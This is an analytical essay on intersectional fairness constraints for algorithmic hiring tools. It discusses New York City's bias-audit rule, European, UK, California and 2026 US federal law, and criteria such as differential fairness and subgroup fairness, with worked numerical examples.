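A percentage threshold is also a strange way to deal with small numbers. The rule's second example is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median. Here 2% is just over three people, so the auditor must report ratios even for groups of four. In a large audit, the auditor can leave out a group of 32. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men in the example score above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate, 75%. If the fourth had too, the benchmark would have been 100%, and the ratio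 for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* records that Holistic AI and retrain.ai, two companies in the field, raised the issue of sample size in their comments on the draft.

The second example also shows why the third table is useful. Asian applicants as a whole have a scoring rate of 41.7% and an impact ratio of 0.65, but the rates for men and women differ widely. 58.3% of Asian men score above the median, compared with only 25% of Asian women, whose impact ratio is 0.33. With 12 people in each group, this would be weak evidence in a real audit, but the employer would know where to look.

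The averaging formula shows that the first example contains an error. The race table lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, or 50%. The intersectional table lists 205 Hispanic men and 190 Hispanic women, 395 in total, of whom the tool selected 172. The selection rates are 43.9% for the men and 43.2% for the women, and no weighted average of those rates can be 50%. The error affects the Hispanic impact ratio, which is 0.97 in the race table but 0.84 when calculated from the combined groups. Anyone who receives a real audit can look for such errors by checking that each marginal rate lies between the rates of its subgroups.

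The department also allows audits to pool data from several employers. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The published ratios can therefore look acceptable even when the tool works badly for one combined group at one company.

Enforcement has been poor. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because the rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weights it above every other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions.

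In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement. The department had received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Of the laws discussed here, New York's requires the most explicit joint comparison, but there are few published results from it.

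### Combined grounds in Europe and California

The European Union's highest court has made the reasoning of Question 17 a rule of law. The pension scheme in *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016) paid a survivor's pension only if the employee had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. David Parris was gay, and Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, when he was 64. Gay employees born before 1951 could never have met the condition, although older heterosexual employees could have and younger gay employees still could.

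The Court of Justice found no discrimination based on sexual orientation alone or age alone, and held that a combination of grounds cannot amount to discrimination if neither ground does so by itself. Its Advocate General, Juliane Kokott, had advised the opposite. The court's rule would make the crossed pattern lawful by definition if applied to selection rates, because that pattern leaves no gap for either attribute alone.

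The 2023 Pay Transparency Directive partly adopts the joint view. Under Article 3, pay discrimination includes discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground, such as ethnic origin, disability or age, but employers need not collect data on any ground other than sex. The pay gap reports compare women with men, and an unexplained gap of 5% or more in a category of workers can trigger a formal assessment. A woman can therefore complain of intersectional pay discrimination, but her employer does not have to produce the figures that would reveal it.

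In the United Kingdom, section 14 of the Equality Act 2010 would allow claims based on two characteristics at once, but the government announced in 2011 that it would not bring the section into force. The section covers only direct discrimination, so it would not apply to a neutral screening tool that produces unequal results.

The section's comparator is someone who has neither characteristic, so a Black woman is compared with a white man. This comparison captures the whole disadvantage in the accumulation pattern, but it shows no disparity in the crossed pattern, where Black women and white men have the same rate. A joint constraint that used only this comparator would miss the crossed pattern, just as univariate constraints do. The comparisons in *Jefferies*, with Black men and with white women, would reveal it.

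California's broader provision, Senate Bill 1137, took effect in January 2025. It amended the state's employment, education and public accommodation laws so that protected characteristics include any combination of them. An employer in California therefore cannot answer a Black woman's claim merely by showing acceptable results for women and for Black applicants. The bill does not set a tolerance or require a table of selection rates.

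### The federal retreat of 2026

While California was extending its law to combinations of protected attributes, the federal government was abandoning disparate impact. A 2025 executive order rejected the theory, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop using it in their civil rights work.

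The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 9, 2026). In the office's view, unequal outcomes can lead to liability only when they indicate a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

Disparate-impact cases have three steps. The worker shows that a particular practice causes unequal outcomes. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact. The opinion keeps these steps but makes each one harder for the worker:

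- Workers must prove that the challenged practice itself caused the gap, and must support this from the start of the case.
- Employers need only show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores count as job-related unless shown otherwise.
- The alternative must serve the employer's purpose just as well, including on cost.

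A worker could offer a model trained under a joint constraint as the alternative, but under the opinion that model would fail the last requirement if it were noticeably less accurate or more expensive.

The main argument for the retreat is that liability for outcomes pushes employers to make decisions by race. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the candidates who passed. The office adds that virtually every employment practice has an adverse impact on some protected group, so the pressure is constant. Joint comparisons strengthen this objection, because comparing 14 groups gives more chances of a low ratio than comparing two sexes and seven racial categories separately.

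A group of former EEOC officials replied on July 1, and Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises their case. They argue that Title VII has always covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, regardless of motive. The opinion, they say, relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that only Justice Scalia signed, and offers no evidence that the established reading pressures employers into race-based decisions. They also call disparate impact one of the few legal guardrails for automated hiring, and warn that the opinion would let employers use unvalidated AI screeners.

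The critics have a stronger argument about the statute. In 1991 Congress required employers to demonstrate business necessity, and a presumption that common tests are job-related shifts much of that burden back to workers. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) gives a more natural example of what an employer has to show, which is that the practice predicts who will perform well. The constitutional argument is harder to dismiss, because the Supreme Court wrote in 2015 that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions.

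That argument is also a greater threat to constraints than to audits. Calculating selection rates treats no applicant differently, but an employer who retrains a tool until the rates converge is changing outcomes with race and sex in mind. The office regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. *Ricci* is less strict. The majority said employers may consider, before they use a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. This favours building a constraint into a tool before anyone applies over changing results afterwards. Title VII also expressly forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, which rules out the most obvious form of post-processing for American hiring.

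Under the opinion, statistics can still help to prove intentional discrimination. The opinion does not limit them to one attribute at a time, so they could include evidence about combined groups. A plant with one Black woman among thousands of workers would be suspicious on any reading. The office also insists that the law protects majority groups equally. A joint constraint does this too, since it also covers white men, who are as badly off as Black women in the crossed pattern.

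According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the opinion binds only the EEOC, which requested it, and not the courts. Workers can still sue under Title VII, and states and cities can enforce their own laws. The opinion has therefore changed who is likely to sue an employer more than it has changed the legal standard.

The EEOC also plans to rescind the guidelines themselves. According to National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but the agency had not issued the rule at the time of the report. The rescission would not change how other agencies interpret the guidelines. It would remove Question 17 from the EEOC's own guidance without replacing it with a joint comparison.

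A second proposal, which affects the categories, would end the EEO-1, a yearly workforce report that larger private employers have had to file since 1966. The EEOC voted 2–1 to issue the proposal on July 21, 2026. Bricker Graydon's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements* advises employers to keep collecting the data until the agency takes final action.

In the proposed rule, the EEOC (2026) argues that collecting race and sex data from every large employer, without any allegation against them, is not narrowly tailored and may encourage stereotyping and quotas. It would still request such records when investigating a complaint. Opponents reply that patterns in the data often first reveal discrimination. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, report that the agency has used the data to set enforcement priorities and inform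 some investigations. Both sides can overstate how much the rule matters for hiring tools, because the form counts employees, not applicants, so it has never measured selection rates.

The form does, however, break down race by sex. From the beginning, employers had to report the men and women in each minority group separately, so the government collected joint counts for decades while its guidelines required comparisons on only one attribute at a time. New York's audit rule defines its categories by reference to the EEO-1 and to the federal regulation that requires it. If the EEOC repeals that regulation, the city's definition will refer to a form that no longer exists, and the city may have to decide for itself which groups an audit should compare.

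## Choosing which groups to protect

New York took its categories from a federal form. An employer or regulator without such a form has to choose the groups before setting any tolerance. The literature offers four main answers:

- Hold every combined group to the same standard, whatever its size.
- Cover a very large class of subgroups, but give small ones less weight.
- Protect a short list of groups chosen for social or legal reasons.
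- Protect each attribute alone.

Whether a tool passes can depend on which groups are protected. In the invented pool of 1,000 applicants discussed earlier, the tool rejects all 20 Black women but passes any constraint on each attribute alone. It fails at any tolerance if every combined group has to meet the same standard.

### The same standard for every combined group

Differential fairness, the criterion of Foulds and colleagues, compares every combined group with every other. For every possible decision y and every two combined groups s and s′, it requires:

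e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | s) / P(Ŷ = y | s′) ≤ e^ε

Group size does not appear in the formula, but each group must have some members. If the employer is unsure who will apply, the inequality must hold for every plausible applicant population.

Ghosh and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the worst-case ratio, which divides the lowest rate among the combined groups by the highest:

min r(s) / max r(s)

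For selection rates, the worst-case ratio is the lowest impact ratio in New York's intersectional table. The same formula works for error rates. In one example, the subgroups' true positive rates range from 0.5 to 0.944, so the worst-case ratio is 0.53.

Differential fairness with a given ε guarantees a worst-case ratio of at least e^(−ε). At ε = 0.223 that ratio is 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. But differential fairness also limits the ratio between rejection rates, which makes it much stricter when most applicants succeed:

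| ε | Smallest ratio allowed | Lowest selection rate allowed if the highest is 50% | Lowest allowed if the highest is 90% | Lowest allowed if the highest is 90%, worst-case ratio only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 0.90 | 45% | 88.9% | 81% |
| 0.223 | 0.80 | 40% | 87.5% | 72% |
| 0.693 | 0.50 | 25% | 80% | 45% |
| 1.099 | 0.33 | 16.7% | 70% | 30% |

When the best-treated group has a selection rate of 90%, its rejection rate is 10%. At ε = 0.223, no other group's rejection rate may exceed 12.5%, so no selection rate may fall below 87.5%. The arrest-record check in the federal agencies' example passes the four-fifths rule but would fail this limit, because its ε is 0.92.

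Foulds and colleagues give a hiring example with an even larger difference. Two groups take a test with a pass mark of 10.5. Their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the group means are 10 and 12. About 31% of the first group and 93% of the second pass, a ratio of about three. The rejection rates differ by a factor of 10.35, so ε is 2.337.

The best reason for a uniform standard is that it protects small groups as much as large ones. If a tool selects 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority, ε is 2.08 whether the minority makes up 40% of the applicants or 1%. Foulds and colleagues require any intersectional criterion to protect minorities, because discrimination often affects small groups most.

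A uniform standard also gives tiny groups great influence over the result. If a combined group consists of one applicant, and the tool rejects that applicant, the worst-case ratio is zero. Foulds and colleagues can reduce this effect by adding a small constant to each group's counts of selections and rejections. The estimated selection rate for the rejected applicant's group is then 1/3 with a constant of 1, but 1/12 with a constant of 0.1. Compared with a group selected at a rate of 50%, the ratios are 0.67 and 0.17, although the data are the same. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* argues more generally that, with many attributes, the constant determines the measure's value and makes the measure uninformative.

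Even with ample data, an employer can shrink a gap by treating the better-off group worse, which philosophers call levelling down. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) compares two models by their true positive rates. The first has rates of 0.50 for the worst-off group and 0.60 for the best-off, and the second has 0.65 and 0.95. The first model scores better on differential fairness because its gap is smaller (0.18 against 0.38 on the log scale), even though both groups do better under the second.

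Maheshwari and colleagues take a weighted average of the relative gap between groups and the absolute performance of the worst-off group. They suggest a weight of 0.75 on absolute performance where errors harm some groups more than others, and 0.25 where no group is much worse off. Levelling down is just as possible with constraints on one attribute at a time, because lowering men's rate closes a gender gap as well as raising women's does. It matters less for selection rates when the number of interviews is fixed, because every interview taken from one applicant goes to another.

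### A large class of subgroups, weighted by size

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, tried to prevent cases like the crossed pattern, in which a classifier looks fair on each listed group but badly violates the same standard on subgroups formed by combining attributes. This "fairness gerrymandering" can be deliberate or accidental. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) explains the name as an analogy with drawing electoral districts to secure a result.

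Kearns and colleagues respond by covering a class of subgroups, 𝒢. Each member of 𝒢 is a function g of the protected attributes that equals 1 for people in the subgroup and 0 for everyone else. One possible class contains all conjunctions, such as "women", "Black women" and "Black women over 40". Facebook's hate speech policy used a class like this, according to a ProPublica investigation they cite.

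A larger class of subgroups uses linear thresholds, which assign points to attribute values and include everyone whose total reaches a cut-off. For example, with one point each for being a woman, being Black and being over 40, a cut-off of two selects people with at least two of these characteristics. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* mainly uses conjunctions, because a linear subgroup can join parts of several groups and is harder to interpret and act on.

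Statistical parity subgroup fairness requires, for every g in 𝒢:

P(g = 1) · |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | g = 1)| ≤ γ

The first factor is the subgroup's share of the population, the second is the gap between the subgroup's selection rate and the overall rate, and γ is the tolerance. A parallel definition compares false positive rates and weights each subgroup by its unqualified members.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to guess in advance which subgroup a tool will treat badly. The class of subgroups still needs some structure. If it contained every possible set of people, any imperfect classifier would fail because it would be unfair to the set it had misclassified. Kearns and colleagues weight each violation by the subgroup's size because, without the weight, no realistic dataset could confirm that every small subgroup meets the standard.

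The effect of the weight is easiest to see in numbers of people. Let n be the number of people in a subgroup, N the number of applicants, r(g) the subgroup's selection rate and r the overall rate. The left side of the definition is then:

(n/N) · |r(g) − r| = |n · r(g) − n · r| / N

This is the absolute difference between the subgroup's actual and expected number of selections, divided by the total number of applicants. In the pool of 1,000, 18 of the 20 Black women would be selected at the overall rate of 90%, but none are, so the value is 18/1,000 = 0.018. White men would receive 342 selections but receive 324, which also gives 0.018. The measure therefore treats excluding all the Black women the same as lowering white men's rate from 90% to 85.3%, and both pass at γ = 0.02.

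At γ = 0.01, the rate of a subgroup with half of the applicants may deviate from the overall rate by up to two percentage points. A subgroup with 10% of the applicants may deviate by up to ten points, and one with 1% by any amount. In New York's first example, 47.5% of 2,571 applicants are selected, so a tool could reject every member of a group of up to 54 people and still satisfy γ = 0.01. All three groups that the city's 2% rule lets an auditor leave out are that small.

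A smaller γ helps, but it tightens the limit for every group. To catch the exclusion of the 20 Black women, γ would have to be below 0.018, which would limit men, who are 68% of that pool, to a deviation of less than 2.7 points.

A rich class partly compensates for the weight. Suppose a tool with an overall selection rate of 50% rejects everyone in ten groups that each make up 2% of the applicants. Each group has a value of only 0.01, but together they make up 20% of the pool and have a value of 0.10, so the constraint exposes the pattern if 𝒢 contains their union. A rich class does not help a small group that is the only one the tool mistreats.

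Foulds and colleagues accept that the weight has a utilitarian defense, since reducing unfairness for a large group benefits more people, but they reject it as an intersectional standard because it gives minorities the least protection. Because weighting also removes the guarantee for single attributes, 𝒢 must include women and Black applicants as groups in their own right.

Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues developed independently, applies the same idea to the accuracy of predicted probabilities. A predictor is calibrated if about 70% of the people it gives a probability of 0.7 turn out to be positive cases, and similarly for other values. Multicalibration requires this, approximately, within every subgroup of a rich class. It prevents a lender from relying on risk scores that are right on average but too high for older Black women. It does not require equal lending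 rates, because accurate scores can differ greatly between groups. For that reason, Foulds and colleagues consider it weaker than parity from a civil rights perspective.

### A short list of groups

A regulator can instead name the groups to protect, often for historical reasons. Crenshaw examined race and sex together because the law had failed Black women in particular. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, recommend starting from this kind of knowledge and then testing the choice on data. In Europe, a list might include Hungarian Roma for housing and French people of Maghrebi origin for employment. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, mention that both groups face discrimination in those markets.

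With a short list, each constraint has a stated purpose, and an auditor can focus on collecting enough data for a few groups. An auditor whose list included Black women would catch the exclusion in the pool of 1,000. But the list may omit the group that a new tool harms, and Kearns and colleagues doubt that anyone can always identify the important subgroups beforehand.

Medical imaging provides some evidence for this doubt. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examines a model that detects enlarged hearts, and compares groups that an algorithm discovered in the data with groups based on recorded categories. The discovered groups had larger disparities, with accuracy ranging from 61% to 92%, although differences in how common the condition was may explain part of that range. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) reports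 a similar result for chest X-rays. Accuracy was around 90% for most discovered groups but below 60% for some, and the recorded categories did not reveal these low-accuracy groups.

However, the groups discovered in the chest X-rays matched visual features of the images, not patients' sex, age or ethnicity. Such groups are useful for finding errors, but patients with similar-looking X-rays are not a protected group. For a discrimination constraint, the search has to stay within the protected attributes, as it does in Kearns and colleagues' approach. A regulator could sensibly set hard limits for a short list of groups and require auditors to search more widely, adding a group to the list when the evidence justifies it.

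A list limited to attributes the law already protects would be easier to defend but slow to change. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, points out that protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is relatively recent. A list based on older law would have left both out.

A list of disadvantaged groups also raises the objection from *DeGraffenreid* that Black women should not have greater standing than others. An employer can reduce this problem by including each listed group's counterparts, such as Black men, white women and white men if the list includes Black women.

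### Each attribute alone

Univariate constraints fail on the crossed pattern, but they apply to larger groups, whose rates are less affected by chance. The four-group New York table contains 390 Black applicants but only 164 Black women. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that standard audits of small intersectional groups often flag gaps that are essentially noise. An employer who retrains a tool in response to such a gap may make it less accurate for no benefit.

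Results for one attribute at a time are also easier to explain. A manager can tell applicants that the tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women. A table of 14 ratios, several based on a few dozen people, is much harder to interpret. Federal guidance also considers attributes one at a time, so lawyers and auditors know how to use the figures.

Research has also tended to treat protected attributes one at a time. Wang and colleagues examined 26 widely cited papers that propose fairness algorithms. Only 16 of the algorithms could handle more than a two-valued attribute, and only seven of those papers reported results for several attributes. This partly explains why univariate tools are easier to obtain, but it doesn't justify preferring them.

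Custom and convenience also do not justify giving Black women less protection than women or Black people as a whole. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) finds no sufficient moral justification for considering single attributes and ignoring their intersections, though it also finds it unclear where to stop intersecting. The most serious argument for using single attributes is that their groups are larger. This is a reason for caution about small samples, but not for ignoring a combined group of several hundred people. A practitioner can constrain both the single attributes and the larger combined groups, as Kim and colleagues do.

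### What the categories leave out

All four approaches depend on the categories in the data. If the race field has only two values, white and non-white, no constraint can reveal that a tool treats Black and Asian applicants differently. Wang and colleagues report that IBM's widely used AI Fairness 360 toolkit codes race this way because many algorithms accept only two groups.

Coarse age bands can hide large gaps in selection rates. American employment law protects workers aged 40 or over, so an auditor might use two bands, under 40 and 40 or over. Suppose a tool selects 50% of applicants under 40, 50% of 300 applicants aged 40 to 54, and 20% of 100 applicants aged 55 or over. The combined rate for applicants aged 40 or over is 42.5%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.85 and passes the four-fifths rule. With three bands, the oldest group has a ratio of 0.40. Adding gender or race would not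 reveal this gap directly, because it lies within a single attribute.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case ratio requires such bands and cannot represent partial membership, for example a person who is half white and half Black. The catch-all category "Other" was the third-largest racial category in the 2010 US census, and in the 2000 census 97% of the people who chose it also identified as Hispanic. An auditor who drops it as a residual category could therefore exclude a large and fairly specific population.

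The right kind of category depends on the tool. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) notes that well-known audits of facial analysis concentrated on physical features such as skin tone because vision systems respond to them. It also cites research in which a five-category measure of self-identified race explained more of the inequality in income, housing and health in the United States than alternative measures did. An auditor of a résumé screener might instead need to know which race a name or an address suggests.

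Finer categories are better for measurement, but not always for training. Wang and colleagues tested this on 2018 Californian census data about Asian and Pacific Islander people. They labelled the same people as one group, two groups, or more than ten groups, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. They trained a baseline model and five fairness algorithms with each set of labels, and in every case measured the largest gap in true positive rates among the finest groups.

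Training with the finest labels did not always produce the smallest gap. In a task on commuting times, the smallest gap, about three percentage points, came from Kearns and colleagues' algorithm trained with two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may overfit small groups, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from being combined. They recommend choosing the training labels by experiment and measuring gaps at the finest level available, even if the training groups are coarser.

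### Kong's objections to parity between combined groups

Kong, a philosopher, argues for three reasons that requiring equal rates across combined groups is a poor interpretation of intersectionality. Kong is criticizing joint constraints, but most of the criticism also applies to one-at-a-time constraints.

Kong's most basic objection is that these constraints focus on attributes when they should focus on oppression. Black women suffer discrimination because racism and sexism operate together, not merely because they have two attributes. Facial analysis systems have made the most errors on Black women, and Kong traces this partly to training data that include few Black women. Dividing the data into smaller groups changes neither that shortage nor the conditions behind it, which include crowdworkers who may think of white or male faces as typical, companies with few Black women among their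 engineers, and a labour market that gives crowdworkers little say.

The criticism accurately describes what a constraint does, since a limit on selection rates cannot diversify a company or repair its data. But researchers also used error rates broken down by group to establish that the systems failed on Black women, and an employer can impose a limit while working on the causes.

Foulds and colleagues also rely on the theory of oppression more than the charge suggests. They favor parity because, they argue, differences in measured merit often result from poverty, discrimination and other structural disadvantages, and so should not automatically justify unequal outcomes. For people who doubt this, they offer a milder measure that subtracts the ε of the original data from the ε of the model, and so counts only the disparity the model adds.

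Constraining gender alone is no closer to studying sexism than constraining gender and race together, so the charge, if it succeeds, counts equally against one-at-a-time constraints.

Kong also presents a dilemma between endless splitting and gerrymandering. At a hypothetical company, Asian men with work visas and degrees from the East Coast have usually succeeded, while Asian men with US citizenship and degrees from the West Coast have not. A hiring model trained on this history will rank the first group higher. If every such difference deserves protection, groups keep dividing until each contains one person. If the designer stops earlier, the choice of groups is arbitrary, and a tool can again be fair to the chosen groups and unfair to others.

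Kearns and colleagues limit protection to subgroups that are large and structured enough to learn about. Kong replies that oppression can make a group small in the data, so statistical relevance is not a neutral test. Some groups are not in the data at all. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary researcher, has described airport body scanners that require the operator to press a button for male or female and then flag a body that fits neither template. An auditor cannot compare false alarm rates for nonbinary passengers if the system has no such category.

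This objection is strong against the claim that statistics alone can select the groups, but weaker against selecting groups at all. A choice is arbitrary if nobody can give a reason for it, and Kong's own emphasis on oppression provides reasons. Asian women have a long record of being discriminated against at work, while no such record is apparent for Asian men with degrees from the West Coast. If evidence of discrimination against these men appeared, the list could change. Kong is right that these judgements are political, which is a good reason to make them in public and explain them.

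Univariate constraints avoid endless splitting across attributes only because they don't combine attributes at all. They are the original case of fairness gerrymandering, so the objection that the choice of groups is arbitrary applies even more strongly to them. They also allow endless splitting within each attribute, since groups such as "Asian" and "over 40" can always be divided further.

Kong's remaining objection is that parity is not the same as fairness. Suppose that 30 white men and three Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, a field with very few Black women. If the programme admits a third of each group, it takes ten white men and one Black woman, and the field's makeup barely changes. Kong thinks that fairness may require admitting two or even all three of the women.

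A symmetric joint constraint would forbid that outcome, because a rate of 67% is twice the rate for white men, but a one-sided minimum for Black women would permit it. The main obstacle in the United States is legal, since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard in 2023. The numbers are also so small that each decision changes the Black women's rate by 33 percentage points.

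Kong adds that some harms are not about distribution. Search results that associated Black girls with pornography were degrading, and selection rates do not measure that harm. Mortgage denial rates are measurable, but equalising them leaves in place the housing and credit history that produced the gap. These limits also apply to a univariate constraint, because equal admission rates for men and women preserve a shortage of women among the applicants. Kong regards parity between combined groups as a step forward, but calls it a weak form of fairness compared with actively using algorithms to reduce oppression.

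### What a standard owes to small groups

Himmelreich and colleagues accept parity's basic aim but argue that existing criteria handle small groups badly. Observed rates mean little when a group has few members. In a group of one, for example, a classifier's accuracy can only be 0% or 100%. They propose requirements that any criterion should meet in dealing with this uncertainty.

One of these requirements, which they call minimal justice, is that the standard should not be lower for groups that are already disadvantaged. Kearns and colleagues' weighting can violate it, because it allows a group one tenth the size of another to have a gap ten times as large. An unweighted criterion, joint or univariate, meets the requirement.

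A criterion should also apply its idea of fairness consistently. If fairness means equality, it should not exclude small numbers of people. Himmelreich and colleagues criticise Molina and Loiseau's probabilistic guarantee because it allows severe discrimination against a few people. New York's exemption for groups below 2% of the data has a similar defect.

Finally, a criterion should not create bad incentives. Suppose a model's accuracy is 15% for a minority and 85% overall. If the minority is 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the minority's share rises to 20%, the weighted gap becomes 0.14, even if the model's accuracy is unchanged. A developer who wants a small weighted gap would do better to leave the minority out of the data. This is a serious problem when the weight comes from the dataset, but an auditor can largely avoid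 it by using the group's share of the real applicant population, which does not change when someone collects extra records.

Himmelreich and colleagues also object to criteria that reward knowingly wrong predictions. If an employer knew exactly who was qualified, and the qualified share differed between groups, it could equalize selection rates only by rejecting some qualified people or selecting some unqualified ones. This objection applies to statistical parity in any form, including univariate constraints. Equal opportunity avoids it because a perfectly accurate tool selects every qualified person in every group.

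Their alternative replaces equality with sufficiency, so that a tool has to perform well enough for each group, with no comparison between groups. Let m be the tool's observed accuracy for a group of n people, and let c be the minimum. An "optimist" presumes that the tool is fair unless the data show that some group is below c. A "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair until the data show that every group is above c. For each group, they compare c with the upper or lower end of the same interval:

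m ± 1.64 · √(m(1 − m)/n)

If a tool is right about 12 of 17 people in a group, m is 71% and the interval runs from 52% to 89%. With a minimum of 75%, the group passes the optimist's test but fails the pessimist's. An employer can therefore benefit from having little data under the optimist's test, as Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge. However, the test's scores tended to rise when they added data step by step in benchmark datasets.

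Sufficiency removes the incentive to level down, because harming the best-off group never helps the tool pass. Sufficiency works better for accuracy than for selection rates. A rule that every group must have a selection rate of at least 40% would allow 40% for Black women and 90% for white men, which is the kind of gap a discrimination constraint is supposed to prevent. Also, when an employer has ten interviews to offer 1,000 applicants, no particular selection rate counts as enough.

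Small groups are also a problem under univariate constraints, though a milder one. New York's first example has only 41 Native American or Alaska Native applicants, counting both sexes, and a constraint on race alone still has to set a standard for them.

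## Writing the constraints and counting them

Once an employer has chosen the groups to protect, the limit has to become a set of inequalities that a computer can check. Calmon and colleagues give two ways to write them. Let p(y | d) be the share of group d that receives outcome y, where y is 1 for selection and 0 for rejection, and let J be some measure of the distance between two probabilities. The target form compares each group with a reference distribution, p_T:

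J(p(y | d), p_T(y)) ≤ ε for every group d and both outcomes y

The pairwise form compares the groups with each other:

J(p(y | d₁), p(y | d₂)) ≤ ε for every two groups d₁ and d₂ and both outcomes y

The target form needs on the order of |D| constraints and the pairwise form on the order of |D|². The variable d runs over the combined groups under joint control and over the values of one attribute at a time under univariate control, but the formulas are otherwise the same. Calmon and colleagues let ε differ between outcomes, groups and pairs, but use a single value in their experiments.

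### The ratio measure

For J they choose a relative gap:

J(p, q) = |p/q − 1|

This measure depends on the order of the two rates. In the four-group New York table, the tool selects 52.2% of white men and 42.0% of Black men. Dividing the higher rate by the lower gives a J of 0.24, and dividing the lower by the higher gives 0.19. With ε = 0.2, the tool passes in one order and fails in the other. The pairwise formula covers both orders, so the stricter one decides, and the constraint amounts to this:

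higher rate / lower rate ≤ 1 + ε

The four-fifths rule corresponds to ε = 0.25, not 0.2, because 1/0.8 = 1.25. Nobody knows before training which of two groups will have the higher rate, so a program has to constrain the ratio in both orders or use a measure that ignores order. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure that ignores order, subtracting the smaller of the two ratios from 1. On that scale, the four-fifths rule corresponds to 0.2.

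A ratio limit also has to cover both selection and rejection. In the federal agencies' arrest-record example, the ratio of selection rates looked harmless but the ratio of rejection rates did not. A limit on differences needs only one constraint to cover both, because two groups' selection rates and rejection rates differ by the same amount.

Yeh and colleagues recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. They prove that the relative gap equals the difference divided by the larger rate. Since no rate exceeds 1, a limit on the relative gap also limits the difference, but a small difference can coincide with a large relative gap. In their example, a model wrongly labels 2% of Black defendants and 1% of white defendants as likely to reoffend. The difference is one percentage point, but Black defendants face the error twice as often. Yeh and colleagues also asked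 five sets of authors why their papers had used differences, and all five said that earlier papers had done so. The recommendation is sound for rare outcomes, but for common ones it holds only if the ratio is also applied to the rarer outcome, as in Calmon and colleagues' formulas.

Calmon and colleagues also prove a result that makes ε easier to interpret. If the target form holds at ε for both outcomes, someone who sees only the decision can guess the person's combined group correctly at most 1 + ε times as often as someone who always names the largest group. With four equal groups and ε = 0.1, that means at most 27.5% of the time, against 25% without seeing the decision.

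If seeing the decision makes it easier to guess an applicant's group, that is evidence of a gap between groups, but a gap can exist without making guessing easier. In the pool of 1,000 applicants where the tool rejects all 20 Black women, white men are the largest group among both the selected (324 of 900) and the rejected (56 of 100). The best guess is "white man" whatever the decision, so seeing the decision doesn't help. Unsuccessful guessing is therefore not evidence that the tool treats small groups equally.

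### How the counts grow

The table counts each pair of groups once, for a single outcome:

| Attributes | Combined groups | Pairs, univariate | Pairs, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) and race (2) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Gender (2) and race (7) | 14 | 22 | 91 |
| Gender (2), race (7) and age (3) | 42 | 25 | 861 |
| Ten two-valued attributes | 1,024 | 10 | 523,776 |

Calmon and colleagues' measure requires four inequalities per pair, one for each combination of order and outcome, so the last row requires more than two million inequalities.

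The number of combined groups is the product of the attribute sizes, |D| = K₁ × K₂ × … × K_k, so it grows exponentially with the number of attributes. The number of pairs to compare, |D|(|D| − 1)/2, grows roughly with the square of |D|. Adding a two-valued attribute such as disability to the third row would double the groups to 84 and roughly quadruple the pairs to 3,486, while the univariate count would rise from 25 to 26.

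The number of univariate constraints also grows quadratically with the number of categories in an attribute. The seven racial categories account for 21 of the 22 univariate pairs in the second row. But the total doesn't grow with the product of the attributes' sizes, because each attribute's pairs are counted separately and then added.

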